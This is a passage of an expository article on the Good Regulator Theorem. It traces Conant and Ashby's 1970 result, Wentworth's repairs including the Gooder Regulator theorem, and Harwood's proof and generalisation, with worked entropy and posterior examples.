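# Alfred Harwood's "A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem"

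## The 1970 theorem and the claim in its title

Alfred Harwood published *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* in November 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where much AI safety research first appears. The post explains a short theorem from cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby presented in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that responds to changing circumstances to keep some outcome under control, such as a control tower or a brain. If the title is right, every regulator that does its job well is a model of whatever it controls, and one could know this without looking inside it. Harwood set out to establish what Conant and Ashby had proved, and concluded that the system's state fully determines a good regulator's action,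 which has little to do with models in the usual sense.

Harwood did a physics PhD on feedback loops in quantum mechanics at University College London, and became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in January 2024, according to Dovetail's *Contributors* page. Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical accounts of what agents are and how they work. Alex Altair, an independent researcher in the field, formed the Dovetail group around a fellowship he advertised in September 2024 in *work with me on agent foundations independent fellowship* (2024). The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on risks such as those from AI, funded the fellowship. It paid $25 an hour for about 20 hours a week over three months, for work on purely mathematical problems. Altair encouraged his four fellows to write explainers. He argues in *Report & retrospective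 on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) that most research is badly explained, and that writing an explanation shows the writer where their own understanding stops.

The theorem needed an explainer. The 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations by Harwood's count, and James Crutchfield wrote a commentary on it, *Requisite Complexity*, as a chapter of *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. Yet Harwood found the paper hard to read. He could find no explanation in control theory textbooks, and a request for a rigorous proof on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange had gone five years without a reply. The best guide he found, a primer by Daniel Scholten, was 44 pages long.

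### States, actions and outcomes

The theorem concerns three random variables. The system state S varies by chance and disturbs the outcome Z. The regulator's response R is the action it takes. S and R together determine Z through a function ψ, so that Z = ψ(R,S). A policy P(R|S) gives the probability of each action in each system state. In this framework, designing a regulator means choosing a policy, without specifying the mechanism that carries it out.

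Take a helmsman who wants to keep a small boat on a straight course. The wind (S) comes from the left or the right, the helmsman steers left or right (R), and the boat's track is the outcome (Z). The function ψ is then a table with four entries:

| | Steer left | Steer right |
|---|---|---|
| Wind from the left | straight | drifts right |
| Wind from the right | drifts left | straight |

A deterministic function assigns exactly one output to each input. Always steering towards the wind is deterministic, since the wind's direction fixes the action, but steering towards the wind with probability 0.9 is not.

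To compare policies Conant and Ashby used Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(Z) = Σ P(z) · log₂(1/P(z))

The sum runs over every possible outcome z. Suppose the wind comes from each side half of the time. A helmsman who always steers left goes straight half of the time and drifts left the other half, so the entropy is 1 bit. If he steers towards the wind nine times in ten, he goes straight with probability 0.9 and drifts to each side with probability 0.05, so the entropy is about 0.57 bits. If he always steers towards the wind, he always goes straight and the entropy is zero.

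### What counts as success

Conant and Ashby began with examples of models in use at the time, such as models of air traffic around New York, hormones in pregnant sheep, and the flow of money among banking centres. People built these models hoping they would help, but a sponsor could always object that another method was better and the model was a waste of time. A proof that modelling is necessary would answer this objection, and an engineer designing a regulator for airport traffic would no longer have to fear that the modelling stage might be useless. The proof would also matter to neurophysiologists, because the idea that the brain builds models of its environment had often been put forward, but only as a suggestion.

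Conant and Ashby based their general account of regulation on a scheme that Sommerhoff published in 1950. At an airport, for example, the primary disturbances (D) include snow, mechanical emergencies and varying demand. S covers events in the rest of the system, such as the positions of aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks, and R covers events in the control tower. Z is the set of all possible results, and G is the subset of good ones. A hunter firing at a passing pheasant fits the same scheme. The bird's angle, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture disturb the shot, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and G is the set of events in which the shot hits the bird. The theorem itself omits D. Conant and Ashby instead put a probability distribution directly on S, which becomes the source of disturbance.

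In the pheasant example, an obvious test of regulation is whether the outcome always lands in G. Conant and Ashby considered that test and another, whether the outcomes, measured on some scale, have a small enough root-mean-square (a kind of average size). They instead defined successful regulation as minimizing the entropy of the outcome, H(Z). Entropy has the advantage that it needs no scale. For example, the distribution of species among the fish in a trawler's net has an entropy, even though species can't be placed along a line.

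This choice leaves out G, because entropy depends on how the probabilities are spread and not on which outcomes they belong to. Harwood borrows an example from Scholten's primer, in which a thermostat almost always holds a room at 350°F. The entropy of the room's temperature is close to zero, so the thermostat is an excellent regulator by this measure, even though the room is too hot to live in. Similarly, a hunter who misses by a yard in the same direction every time does as well as one who always hits.

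Replying to a critic of the measure, Harwood said that reducing entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, but he did not claim that it is sufficient. He gave the example of a thermostat that achieves an average of 25°C by letting the temperature range evenly from −25°C to 75°C. A better one would keep it in a narrow band around 25°C. He added that he came to the theorem from agent foundations, not from a wish to make better thermostats, and that he was interested in reducing entropy as one component of pursuing a goal.

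### Sensing the cause and sensing the error

A regulator can detect a disturbance in two ways. Under cause control, it senses the disturbance directly and can act before the outcome changes. Under error control, it responds only after the disturbance has had an effect, which it then corrects.

Conant and Ashby use a cow as an example. When its blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver generate more heat. This is error control, because the blood must cool before the centre responds. But if ice-cold air is blown past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature there rising without first falling. Nerves in the skin detect the cold, so the body responds to the cause and keeps the error-controlled reflex only as a reserve.

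An earlier cybernetics text, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), argues by contradiction that error control cannot be perfect. If a regulator that learns about disturbances only through the error succeeded completely, the error would always be zero. The regulator would then receive no information about the disturbances, and without that information it could not have succeeded. Conant concluded in a 1969 paper, "The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes", that under error control some variation in Z must remain, so H(Z) cannot fall to zero. On that ground Conant and Ashby called error control primitive and inferior, and said they would consider cause-controlled regulation from there on, though much of the argument would also hold for error control.

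This helps to explain a strong assumption in the theorem. The policy P(R|S) lets the action depend on the exact value of S, so the regulator has, as Harwood notes, perfect information about the system state. (Readers of his post went on to dispute whether an ordinary thermostat, which senses the temperature of the room it heats, fits the description at all.)

### The search for a definition of "model"

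Conant and Ashby found "regulation" easy to define but acknowledged that "model" was much harder. They started with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at about one hundredth of full size, which anybody would call a model. A model of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights of the mountains. Mercator's projection distorts the shapes of countries, and a subway map keeps only the connections between stations. A flow of electrons through conducting sheets can represent the flow of underground water in Arizona. One can continue in small steps like these without finding a natural boundary between model and non-model.

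The mathematical term "isomorphism" is stricter, but it turned out to have the same problem. In group theory, where the idea began, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way elements combine. Combining two elements and then applying the mapping gives the same result as applying the mapping to each and then combining them. An isomorphism is a homomorphism that also pairs the elements one to one. A similar condition for machines is that corresponding inputs lead through corresponding internal states to corresponding outputs. A weaker version treats the machines as black boxes and compares only their inputs and outputs. Conant and Ashby went through several more variants and conceded that, with so many definitions, one could apparently make "practically any assertion one likes" true by adjusting them. They gave their own title as an example of such an assertion.

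They still thought one case was worth stating separately, and it is essentially the black-box case. Let the regulator and the system receive the same input i and respond with ρ(i) and σ(i) respectively. The regulator is a model of the system if there is a mapping h such that ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every i. The regulator's actions are then "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping h".

The mapping h is much weaker than an isomorphism in the group theorist's sense, because it may send many system states to the same action. It also doesn't have to preserve anything about how one state leads to another, and in the theorem S has no such dynamics, only a list of states with their probabilities. Conant and Ashby nevertheless wrote in their abstract that the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated".

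### The theorem and what its authors drew from it

For fixed probabilities P(S) and a fixed function ψ, a policy P(R|S) is optimal if it makes H(Z) as small as possible. The theorem states that the simplest optimal regulator produces actions related to the system states by a mapping h: S → R, so in each system state one action has probability 1. The proof takes less than a page and relies on the fact that entropy falls when a distribution becomes more lopsided. In the boat example, h maps wind from the left to steering left and wind from the right to steering right.

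Conant and Ashby wrote that if P(S) drifts slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which P(S) is roughly constant. As P(S) changes, so does h, and the regulator becomes what they called a time-varying model. They also held that the theorem applies to their diagram of error control, in which information about the disturbance reaches the regulator through S. They considered the modelling stronger under cause control, where the regulator and the system share an input.

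The theorem's restriction to the "simplest" optimal regulators is more important. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and described these as "unnecessarily complex". Harwood gives the example of a system state s₂ in which two actions, r₁ and r₂, both lead to the outcome z₁. A regulator could always choose r₁, always choose r₂, or toss a coin between them, with the same outcome and the same entropy. But the coin-tosser's action is not a deterministic function of S, so it is not a model by the 1970 definition. The "every" in the title therefore holds only if a good regulator must avoid unnecessary randomness as well as minimise entropy. Harwood leaves readers to debate whether that criterion is convincing. It relies on a narrow idea of complexity, since a policy with a million arbitrary entries counts as simple as long as each state has one action.

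Conant and Ashby drew much broader conclusions from the theorem. They wrote that its first effect was to make model-making compulsory rather than optional. Where regulation succeeds, they argued, somebody must have built a sufficiently similar model, either explicitly or in the course of improving the regulator. They also claimed that the theorem laid the foundation for a "theoretical neurology". Hydraulic engineers know what a heart should do as a pump and can measure how efficiently it does it, and the theory of regulation would supply the same kind of standard for the brain. "There can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment", they concluded. The abstract adds the more specific corollary that the brain must learn by forming models, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival.

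The theorem does not concern learning. Its proof compares finished policies against a fixed P(S), and Harwood has made the same point in a comment, that good regulator theorems are about optimal behaviour, not how a regulator acquires it. The talk of building a model is also hard to justify. A model that somebody has built, or that a brain has formed, sounds like something inside the regulator, assembled from information about the outside world, but Conant and Ashby proved only that one definite action follows each system state. A brain could meet that condition by consulting an internal picture of its surroundings, or by reflex, as the cow may do when cold air reaches its skin. Because of this gap between the result and its description, John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), called the title and summary possibly the most misleading he had seen on any maths paper.

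## Early doubts and John Wentworth's repair, 2016 to 2022

John Baez, a mathematical physicist, got stuck when he tried to read the 1970 paper for a blog post in 2016. He complained that Conant and Ashby used basic notation in non-standard ways and never clearly stated their assumptions or conclusions, so he offered his own guess at the core of the theorem. The fullest explanation before Harwood's was Daniel Scholten's *A Primer for Conant and Ashby's Good-Regulator Theorem*. According to *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the first 15 of the primer's 44 pages cover mappings and conditional probability at roughly high-school level, and later pages work through the calculus behind the entropy property the proof needs.

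Baez and Scholten were trying to make the theorem readable. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, posted a better theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* on 9 February 2021.

### What Wentworth objected to

In Wentworth's restatement, Conant and Ashby had proved that an optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first determines the system state S and then chooses its action from S alone. "Equivalent" means only that the two respond to the same inputs in the same way.

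One of his two objections was that the 1970 definition of a model is too broad. Suppose a system has a thousand states and the right response to each is to repeat it. A regulator that copies its input to its output (an identity function) then counts as a model of the system, however complicated the system is.

The other objection concerned the assumption that the regulator has perfect knowledge of S. Wentworth accused Conant and Ashby of explaining a problem in which the regulator has some information about the system, then solving one in which it observes S directly, without pointing out that the two are not equivalent. This strengthens the first objection, because a regulator that already has S does not need to reconstruct it.

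Wentworth thought his readers would be more familiar with expected utility, the average of a score attached to each outcome, than with entropy, but he did not consider the use of entropy a fault. The commenter TurnTrout thought this was too generous, because a regulator could minimise entropy by letting a city's streets fill with garbage every time instead of cleaning them with mixed success.

Wentworth replied that you can choose which variable's entropy to minimise. He proposed shifting all the utilities below zero and having each outcome trigger coin flips, with one bit of entropy for every unit its utility is below zero. Worse outcomes then produce more randomness, so minimising the entropy of the flips should maximise expected utility.

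Another commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* found that this doesn't quite work, because the total entropy also includes the uncertainty about which utility will result. Suppose one action gives a utility of −1 or −2 with equal probability, and another always gives −2. The first is better on average, at −1.5, but its flips have an entropy of 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 bits, against 2 bits for the second, so a regulator that minimises entropy would choose the second. The commenter's correction makes the utility of an outcome depend on its probability, which the regulator's policy affects. Wentworth acknowledged that the 1970 proof does not cover his construction.

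### Regulators that see only part of the picture

In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator receives an observation X instead of S, and X must contain enough information to recover S exactly. He found that the original proof still works, and he suspected that Conant and Ashby had meant this setup.

Suppose the helmsman cannot feel the wind but can see a flag, which is red or blue and blows to the left or the right, so there are four possible observations but only two winds. The repaired theorem implies that a good helmsman ignores the colour. This has some content, since he could have steered by colour, whereas a helmsman who receives S directly has no irrelevant detail to ignore. But it doesn't follow that he works out where the wind is coming from, since he may have memorised a response to each of the four observations without knowing how the flag relates to the wind.

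The second repair drops the requirement that X reveal S, and replaces entropy with expected utility. What the regulator has to go on is now the posterior P(S|X), the probability of each system state given the observation. If u is the utility of an outcome, then for each observation x the regulator should choose the action r that maximises

Σ P(s|x) · u(ψ(r,s))

where the sum runs over the system states s. The observation enters this expression only through the posterior. Perhaps a dark cloud and a heavy swell each mean that the wind is from the left with probability 0.8. The helmsman then faces the same problem in both cases, and Wentworth counted any difference in his response as unnecessary complexity in Conant and Ashby's sense. So the simplest optimal regulator's action is a deterministic function of the posterior. If X does reveal S, the posterior puts all its weight on one state and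 the action is again a function of S.

Harwood points out in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) that the result holds if one reads the posterior as an ordinary conditional distribution. The regulator does not need to have beliefs, although the word "posterior" suggests that it revises them.

The second repair relies on a property that utility has and entropy lacks. Overall expected utility is a weighted sum over observations:

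E[u(Z)] = Σ P(x) · E[u(Z) | X = x]

The action taken after one observation affects only that observation's term, so the regulator can maximise the total by maximising each term separately. Entropy doesn't add up this way. When the helmsman always steers left, his track is certain for each wind, so its entropy is zero, but over both winds together its entropy is 1 bit.

His best action in one wind can therefore depend on what he does in the other. Steering left in a wind from the right adds a bit of entropy if he holds the boat straight in the other wind. If he lets the boat drift in the other wind, steering left adds none, because the two winds lead to different tracks whatever he does in the wind from the right.

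Wentworth did not know whether his result would still hold if the goal were again to minimise entropy. In that case, he could not say whether the simplest regulator that minimises H(Z) with imperfect information must also act as a function of the posterior. He compared the difficulty to problems in embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and did not pursue it. Harwood showed four years later that the regulator must act this way.

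### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Both repairs still establish only an equivalence. Wentworth wanted to show that a regulator must store something like a model, so he split its information into two parts and took the first away before the regulator could act. People now call the result the Gooder Regulator theorem.

The regulator first receives X. It keeps a summary M of X and loses the rest. Later it receives Y, which selects the task (Wentworth's word is "game"), and it chooses its action R from M and Y alone. How well it does depends on R, on S and on the task, but not on X directly. The theorem has four conditions:

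1. The regulator makes optimal decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to carry what it needs from the first stage until it acts.
3. Storage is costly, so M contains as little information as optimal play allows.
4. The tasks are varied enough. Whenever two observations give different posteriors, at least one value of Y makes the best action differ between them.

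Under these conditions M is equivalent to the posterior. Two observations lead to the same M exactly when they lead to the same P(S|X).

The proof has two directions. Suppose first that two observations give the same posterior. The regulator then faces the same problem after either observation, whichever task Y selects, so the same strategy (a plan of what to do for each value of Y) is best in both cases. Wentworth assumed a unique best strategy to keep the proof short, and argued that the conclusion holds without that assumption. If M differed between the two observations, it would store information that the regulator never uses, which the third condition forbids, so M must be the same for both.

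Now suppose the posteriors differ. By the fourth condition, there is some task on which the best actions differ. If M were the same for both observations, the regulator would have the same M and Y in both cases and could not respond differently. It would then choose a suboptimal action after at least one of the observations, which would violate the first condition. So M must differ between the two observations.

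Wentworth's argument depends heavily on the later input Y. If there were only one task and it were known in advance, the regulator could choose its action as soon as it received X and store only that action. Wentworth explained to a reader that a strategy includes a response to every possible task, and that changing any one of those responses is enough to make M differ.

### Bets at two prices

A small example shows how the tasks determine what the regulator has to remember. Suppose S is 0 or 1, and the regulator makes one of three possible observations, which put the probability that S = 1 at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9. The regulator can later buy a bet that costs t and pays 1 if S = 1, where t corresponds to Y. If p is the probability that S = 1, the expected profit is p − t, so the regulator should buy when p is greater than t.

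| Probability that S = 1 | Profit from buying at t = 0.5 | Profit from buying at t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.3 (decline) | −0.1 (decline) |
| 0.4 | −0.1 (decline) | +0.1 (buy) |
| 0.9 | +0.4 (buy) | +0.6 (buy) |

If the price is always 0.5, the regulator declines at posteriors of both 0.2 and 0.4, so it doesn't need to distinguish them and M can be a single yes or no. The fourth condition fails because the two posteriors require the same action in the only task.

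If the price may also be 0.3, then at that price the regulator should decline at 0.2 and buy at 0.4. It writes M before it sees the price, so M has to keep all three observations apart. If the observations are equally likely, the entropy of M rises from about 0.92 bits to 1.58.

Merging 0.2 and 0.4 would now cost the regulator money. If the two observations are equally common and the price is 0.3, a regulator that can tell them apart makes 0.1 in half of the cases, while one that cannot breaks even on average whether or not it buys.

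*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply on the same forum, is less favorable and treats the whole subject as a corollary of the minimal map theorem, an earlier result that Wentworth also used. Under that theorem, the posterior is the smallest summary of some data that keeps everything relevant to a question. The reply adds that a regulator with one fixed aim only has to predict how much utility its actions will bring, which may require much less than a model of the environment. The bet at a single price is an example. Wentworth commented that he fully endorsed the reply's view of the original theorem and at least somewhat endorsed it for his own.

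### How much of a model M is

The theorem does not determine how the regulator encodes M. In the betting example, M could consist of the numbers 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, but the letters A, B and C would work equally well, as long as the regulator has a table giving the right response to each letter at each price. Wentworth acknowledged this, though he also wrote that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior".

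A later commenter on *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* disputed that wording because quite different systems can lead to the same M. In the example, the regulator could have used the same three letters and the same table if the three probabilities had been 0.1, 0.45 and 0.8. The commenter thought that one could recover the posterior from M together with the regulator's best strategies, and so preferred to locate the model in the regulator as a whole. Even then, recovering the posterior requires a rich set of tasks. With prices of 0.3 and 0.5, the regulator's bets show only whether a probability is below 0.3, between 0.3 and 0.5, or above 0.5.

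The theorem establishes which observations the regulator must tell apart, but not whether its internal structure resembles the system's. Wentworth seems to have regarded the second question as the larger one. He told a reader that the post was a side project, and that he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the system's structure as well as its input-output behaviour.

It is also unclear how often real systems meet the conditions. Few make perfectly optimal decisions, and a nearly optimal system can merge similar posteriors with little loss in performance. A system with ample memory would still have to tell different posteriors apart, since that half of the proof doesn't use the third condition, but it might store much else, even all of X. The second condition matters most for any claim about what is inside a system, because Wentworth assumed the bottleneck at M and did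 not derive it. Readers soon applied the theorem to neural networks, and he cautioned that each case would need care in deciding which parts of the network count as X, Y, M and so on.

Wentworth's post also sent people back to the 1970 paper. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem*, which appeared on LessWrong in August 2022, called the paper barely comprehensible and its main theorem correct but trivial. The post objected to the word "isomorphism" because, by Conant and Ashby's definition, a function that always gives the same output is isomorphic to every other function. It also rejected the conclusion that a regulator needs a model to act optimally, with a simple counterexample in which S has no effect on the outcome. The regulator can then choose the best action without using S, and nobody could work out S from the regulator's actions. The counterexample does not apply to the Gooder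 Regulator theorem. If S never affects the outcome, no task can make the best action depend on S, so the theorem's fourth condition fails as soon as two observations give different posteriors.

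## Harwood's proof of November 2024 and his generalisation of January 2025

Harwood wrote his explainer to prove only the original theorem. He left out Wentworth's additions and discussed what counts as a model in a few paragraphs at the end. Readers need only a basic familiarity with entropy and conditional probability to follow the explainer.

Harwood calls a regulator good if it minimises the outcome entropy H(Z) and contains no unnecessary complexity. The theorem is that a good regulator's action R is a deterministic function of the system state S. Most of the proof uses only the entropy criterion.

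### Why uneven distributions have less entropy

If outcome a is at least as likely as outcome b, moving some probability from b to a lowers the entropy, provided all other probabilities stay the same. For example, three outcomes with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.57 bits. Moving 0.1 from the second outcome to the first gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which have an entropy of 1.49 bits.

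Scholten's primer proves this with calculus. If the two probabilities are p + δ and q − δ, where p is at least as large as q, the derivative of the entropy with respect to δ is log₂((q − δ)/(p + δ)). This is negative for any positive δ, because q − δ is then smaller than p + δ.

Harwood also gives an argument without derivatives. Let λ be the combined probability of a and b. The entropy then splits into three parts:

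H(Z) = g(λ) + λ · H(Z′) + (1 − λ) · H(Y)

Here g(λ) is the uncertainty about whether the outcome is one of the pair, H(Z′) is the uncertainty about which of the pair it is, and H(Y) is the uncertainty among the remaining outcomes. Moving probability from b to a does not affect λ or H(Y), so only H(Z′) changes. The entropy of a two-way choice is highest, at 1 bit, when the odds are even, and it falls as they become more uneven.

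### The lemma about outcomes

The main lemma is that a regulator with the lowest possible H(Z) makes Z a deterministic function of S. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some state s the regulator sometimes takes r₁, which leads to outcome a, and sometimes takes r₂, which leads to a different outcome b. If the total probability of a over all states is at least that of b, the regulator could replace r₂ with r₁ in s. This moves probability from b to a, which lowers H(Z). If b is more likely, replacing r₁ with r₂ lowers H(Z) in the same way. In both cases, the original regulator did not minimise H(Z).

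The better action in s therefore depends on what happens in the other states. Suppose the regulator takes r₂ nine times in ten when the state is s, but a is still the more common outcome overall. It should switch entirely to r₁, even though it rarely takes that action in s. Wentworth's informal version of the argument in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* uses the same rule of choosing the outcome with the higher overall probability.

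### From outcomes to actions

Harwood estimates that the lemma contains 90% of the substance of the theorem. But the lemma is about Z, whereas the claim in the 1970 title is about R. A regulator can satisfy the lemma and still take several different actions in the same state, as long as they all lead to the same outcome, and only the ban on unnecessary complexity rules this out.

How much the ban excludes depends on ψ. In the earlier helmsman example, steering left and steering right lead to different tracks in either wind, so the lemma already requires a single action in each wind and the ban excludes nothing more. If the regulator's actions never affect the outcome, every policy minimises entropy, including choosing actions at random, and only the ban makes R a deterministic function of S.

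The ban on randomness does not raise the minimum achievable H(Z). For each state, one can pick any one of the actions that an optimal regulator takes there and give it probability 1 without changing H(Z). So even when randomness is allowed, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Conant and Ashby pointed out that this narrows the search for the best regulator to the mappings from S to R. With three states and three actions, there are 27 such mappings but infinitely many policies P(R|S).

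### Harwood's three-state example

Harwood illustrates the proof with a system in which S, R and Z each have three values and the states are equally likely. In s₁, the action r₁ leads to z₁ and r₂ leads to z₃. In s₂, both r₂ and r₃ lead to z₁. The regulators he compares also obtain z₁ in s₃, so they differ only in their actions in s₁ and s₂. The table adds one more regulator, which always takes r₂ in s₁.

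| Policy in s₁ | Policy in s₂ | P(z₁) | P(z₃) | Entropy | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ or r₂, equally often | r₂ | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0.65 bits | No |
| always r₁ | r₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| always r₁ | r₂ or r₃, at random | 1 | 0 | 0 | No, unnecessarily complex |
| always r₂ | r₂ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.92 bits | No |

Randomising in s₁ makes regulation worse because it produces z₃ one time in six. Since z₁ is the more common outcome, the regulator should always take r₁ there. Randomising in s₂ doesn't affect the outcome and fails only the second criterion. The regulator can meet that criterion by always taking r₂ or always taking r₃ in s₂, so the theorem doesn't pick out a single best regulator.

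The added regulator is deterministic but does worse than the coin-tosser, so not every deterministic regulator is good. The theorem shows only that good regulators are deterministic.

### A correction about the probabilities of the states

The proof assumes nothing about P(S). In an earlier version of the explainer, Harwood concluded from this that changing P(S) would change the final entropy but not the optimal regulator. He later replaced this with the weaker claim that changing P(S) does not change the properties of a good regulator. The earlier claim was false and conflicted with the 1970 paper, in which Conant and Ashby noted that the mapping from states to actions changes with P(S).

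Suppose a boat can land at harbour a or harbour b. In a light wind (s₁) the helmsman can reach either one. However he steers, a gale from the west (s₂) drives the boat to a, and a gale from the east (s₃) drives it to b. He therefore chooses where to land only in a light wind.

| P(s₁), P(s₂), P(s₃) | Entropy if he chooses a | Entropy if he chooses b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.88 bits | 1 bit |
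| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.88 bits |

When west gales are more common, choosing a lands the boat at one harbour with probability 0.7, while choosing b splits the landings evenly. When east gales are more common, b is the better choice. The boat and harbours, and therefore ψ, are the same in both rows, and only the weather statistics differ. In both rows the best policy is deterministic, which is all that Harwood claims in his corrected sentence.

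His three-state example could not have exposed the mistake, because one of its policies produces z₁ in every state. The outcome then has zero entropy, so that policy is optimal whatever the states' probabilities.

### Harwood's verdict on models

Harwood concludes that a good regulator must depend on the system in a particular way, and that this dependence is not what people normally mean by a model. If R is a deterministic function of S, anyone who knows the state can predict the action, so H(R|S) = 0. But with a model, one ought to be able to learn something about S by looking at R. Harwood grants that this is sometimes possible. If each state has its own action, for instance, one can work out S exactly from R.

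The theorem doesn't require it, though, because R may be the same whatever S is. In the harbour example, steering has no effect in a gale, so when west gales are more common, a helmsman who steers for a in every wind achieves the lowest possible entropy. His action is a deterministic function of the wind, but a constant one, so watching the tiller would tell you nothing about the wind. Harwood does not think it sensible to call such a regulator a model of S. Another helmsman might steer for b in east gales and for a otherwise. His steering carries some information about the wind, but he lands in the same places as the first helmsman and counts as equally good.

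Harwood says that, on a very generous reading, determinism is a necessary but not sufficient condition for a regulator to model its environment. Even this may be too generous. A helmsman with a good chart and barometer has a model of his surroundings, but if he tosses a coin between two actions he knows to be equally good, his actions are not a deterministic function of S. Harwood himself considers the result a neat theorem about random variables and entropy that has little to do with models on its own.

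### The January 2025 theorem

Wentworth had been unsure whether a regulator with imperfect information must act on the posterior alone to minimise entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, which Harwood posted in January 2025, proves that it must.

The new theorem lifts two restrictions. The 1970 theorem requires the regulator to observe S exactly, so it doesn't apply if, for example, the state is a string of ten bits and the regulator observes only the first five. In Harwood's version the regulator receives an observation X, and S depends on X with some randomness, which allows for influences that the regulator cannot observe. The 1970 theorem also requires R and S to determine Z completely, whereas in the new theorem they need only determine the probabilities P(Z|R,S). Harwood at first believed that his proof still required Z to be a deterministic function of R and S, and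 he added a footnote when he realised that it did not.

A good regulator has the same two properties as before, minimum entropy and no unnecessary complexity. According to the theorem, its action is a deterministic function of X, and it takes the same action after any two observations that give the same posterior P(S|X).

To prove the first part, consider a single observation x₀, and hold fixed whatever the regulator does after all the others. Suppose that after x₀ it takes action r_a with probability q and action r_b with probability 1 − q. Let Q_a be the overall distribution of outcomes that would result if it always took r_a after x₀:

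Q_a(Z) = P(X≠x₀) · P(Z|X≠x₀) + P(X=x₀) · P(Z|X=x₀, R=r_a)

Define Q_b in the same way for r_b. The actual distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two:

P(Z) = q · Q_a(Z) + (1 − q) · Q_b(Z)

Entropy is concave, which means that a mixture has at least as much entropy as the weighted average of its parts:

H(Z) ≥ q · H(Q_a) + (1 − q) · H(Q_b)

If the regulator randomises, the two sides are equal only when Q_a and Q_b are identical. This leaves four cases, which *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* considers in turn. The harbour example can illustrate all four if x₀ is the wind and the two actions are steering for a and steering for b.

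| Case | Harbour example | Policies with the least entropy |
|---|---|---|
| H(Q_a) is lower | light wind, west gales more common | always r_a |
| H(Q_b) is lower | light wind, east gales more common | always r_b |
| Equal entropies, different distributions | light wind, both gales equally common | always r_a or always r_b, but no mixture |
| Q_a and Q_b are identical | any gale | any mixture |

Randomising between two actions can raise the entropy even when both actions give the same entropy. If the three winds have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, the boat lands at the helmsman's chosen harbour with probability 0.6, and the entropy is 0.97 bits whichever harbour he chooses. If he tosses a coin in a light wind, the landings split evenly and the entropy rises to 1 bit. A regulator can randomise without raising the entropy only when the two distributions are identical, and in that case the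 ban on unnecessary complexity applies. The same inequality covers a regulator that randomises among more than two actions.

Wentworth had worried that, with entropy, the best action after one observation depends on what the regulator does after the others. Harwood's proof allows for this dependence because Q_a and Q_b describe the outcomes over all observations, and so include the effects of the regulator's other actions. The proof shows that, whatever the regulator does after the other observations, some single action after x₀ is at least as good as any mixture, but it doesn't determine which one.

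### Dropping the uniqueness assumption

Conant and Ashby assumed that all policies that achieve the minimum entropy produce the same distribution of outcomes. They wrote that allowing several distributions would complicate the proof without essentially changing it. Wentworth kept the assumption in his account of their theorem, also to save work.

The assumption fails in the harbour example when the two gales are equally common. Always choosing a gives landing probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and always choosing b gives 0.4 and 0.6. Both policies are optimal, but their distributions differ. This does not affect Harwood's proof, because he starts from one policy and asks whether it could be improved, without comparing optimal policies. The 1970 lemma works in the same way, so the assumption seems to have been unnecessary from the start.

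### Why only the posterior matters

The second part of the theorem depends on how an observation can affect the outcome. X influences Z only through S and through the regulator's action, so for any action r:

P(Z|X=x, R=r) = Σ P(Z|R=r, S=s) · P(s|x)

The sum runs over the system states, and x appears only in the posterior P(s|x). The regulator therefore has the same choice of outcome distributions after any two observations with the same posterior.

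Return to the dark cloud and the heavy swell, each of which puts the probability of a wind from the left at 0.8, and suppose that the helmsman sees them equally often. If he steers left after the cloud and right after the swell, the boat goes straight half of the time, drifts right with probability 0.4 and drifts left with probability 0.1. The entropy is 1.36 bits. As far as the outcomes are concerned, he might as well have received a single signal and tossed a coin, so the concavity argument applies and he would do better to treat the two signals alike. Always steering left gives 0.72 bits. (So does always steering right, although the boat then drifts right four times in five.)

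If the two actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes, treating the signals alike does not lower the entropy. Harwood then argues that different responses would be unnecessary complexity. This stretches the term, which he defines earlier in the post as unnecessary randomness, though Wentworth had also used it in this wider sense. A helmsman who always steers one way after a cloud and the other way after a swell is following a fixed rule, with no randomness. The claim that a good regulator acts on the posterior alone therefore requires a stricter idea of simplicity than the claim that it is deterministic.

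Even when X reveals S exactly, several observations can reveal the same state, such as a red flag and a blue flag blowing the same way. The first part of the theorem makes the action a function of X, which still allows a different action for each colour. But observations that reveal the same state share a posterior, so the second part makes the action a function of S, as in the original result.

Harwood considers two senses in which the regulator might be a model. In the first, the regulator takes in information from X and uses it to act. He finds this sense slightly trivial, since the rule may give the same action for every observation. In the second, which is closer to Wentworth's, a good regulator is equivalent to one that calculates the posterior, discards the observation and then decides. But it may respond in the same way to quite different posteriors, so an onlooker cannot in general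 recover the posterior from its actions.

### Behaviour and structure

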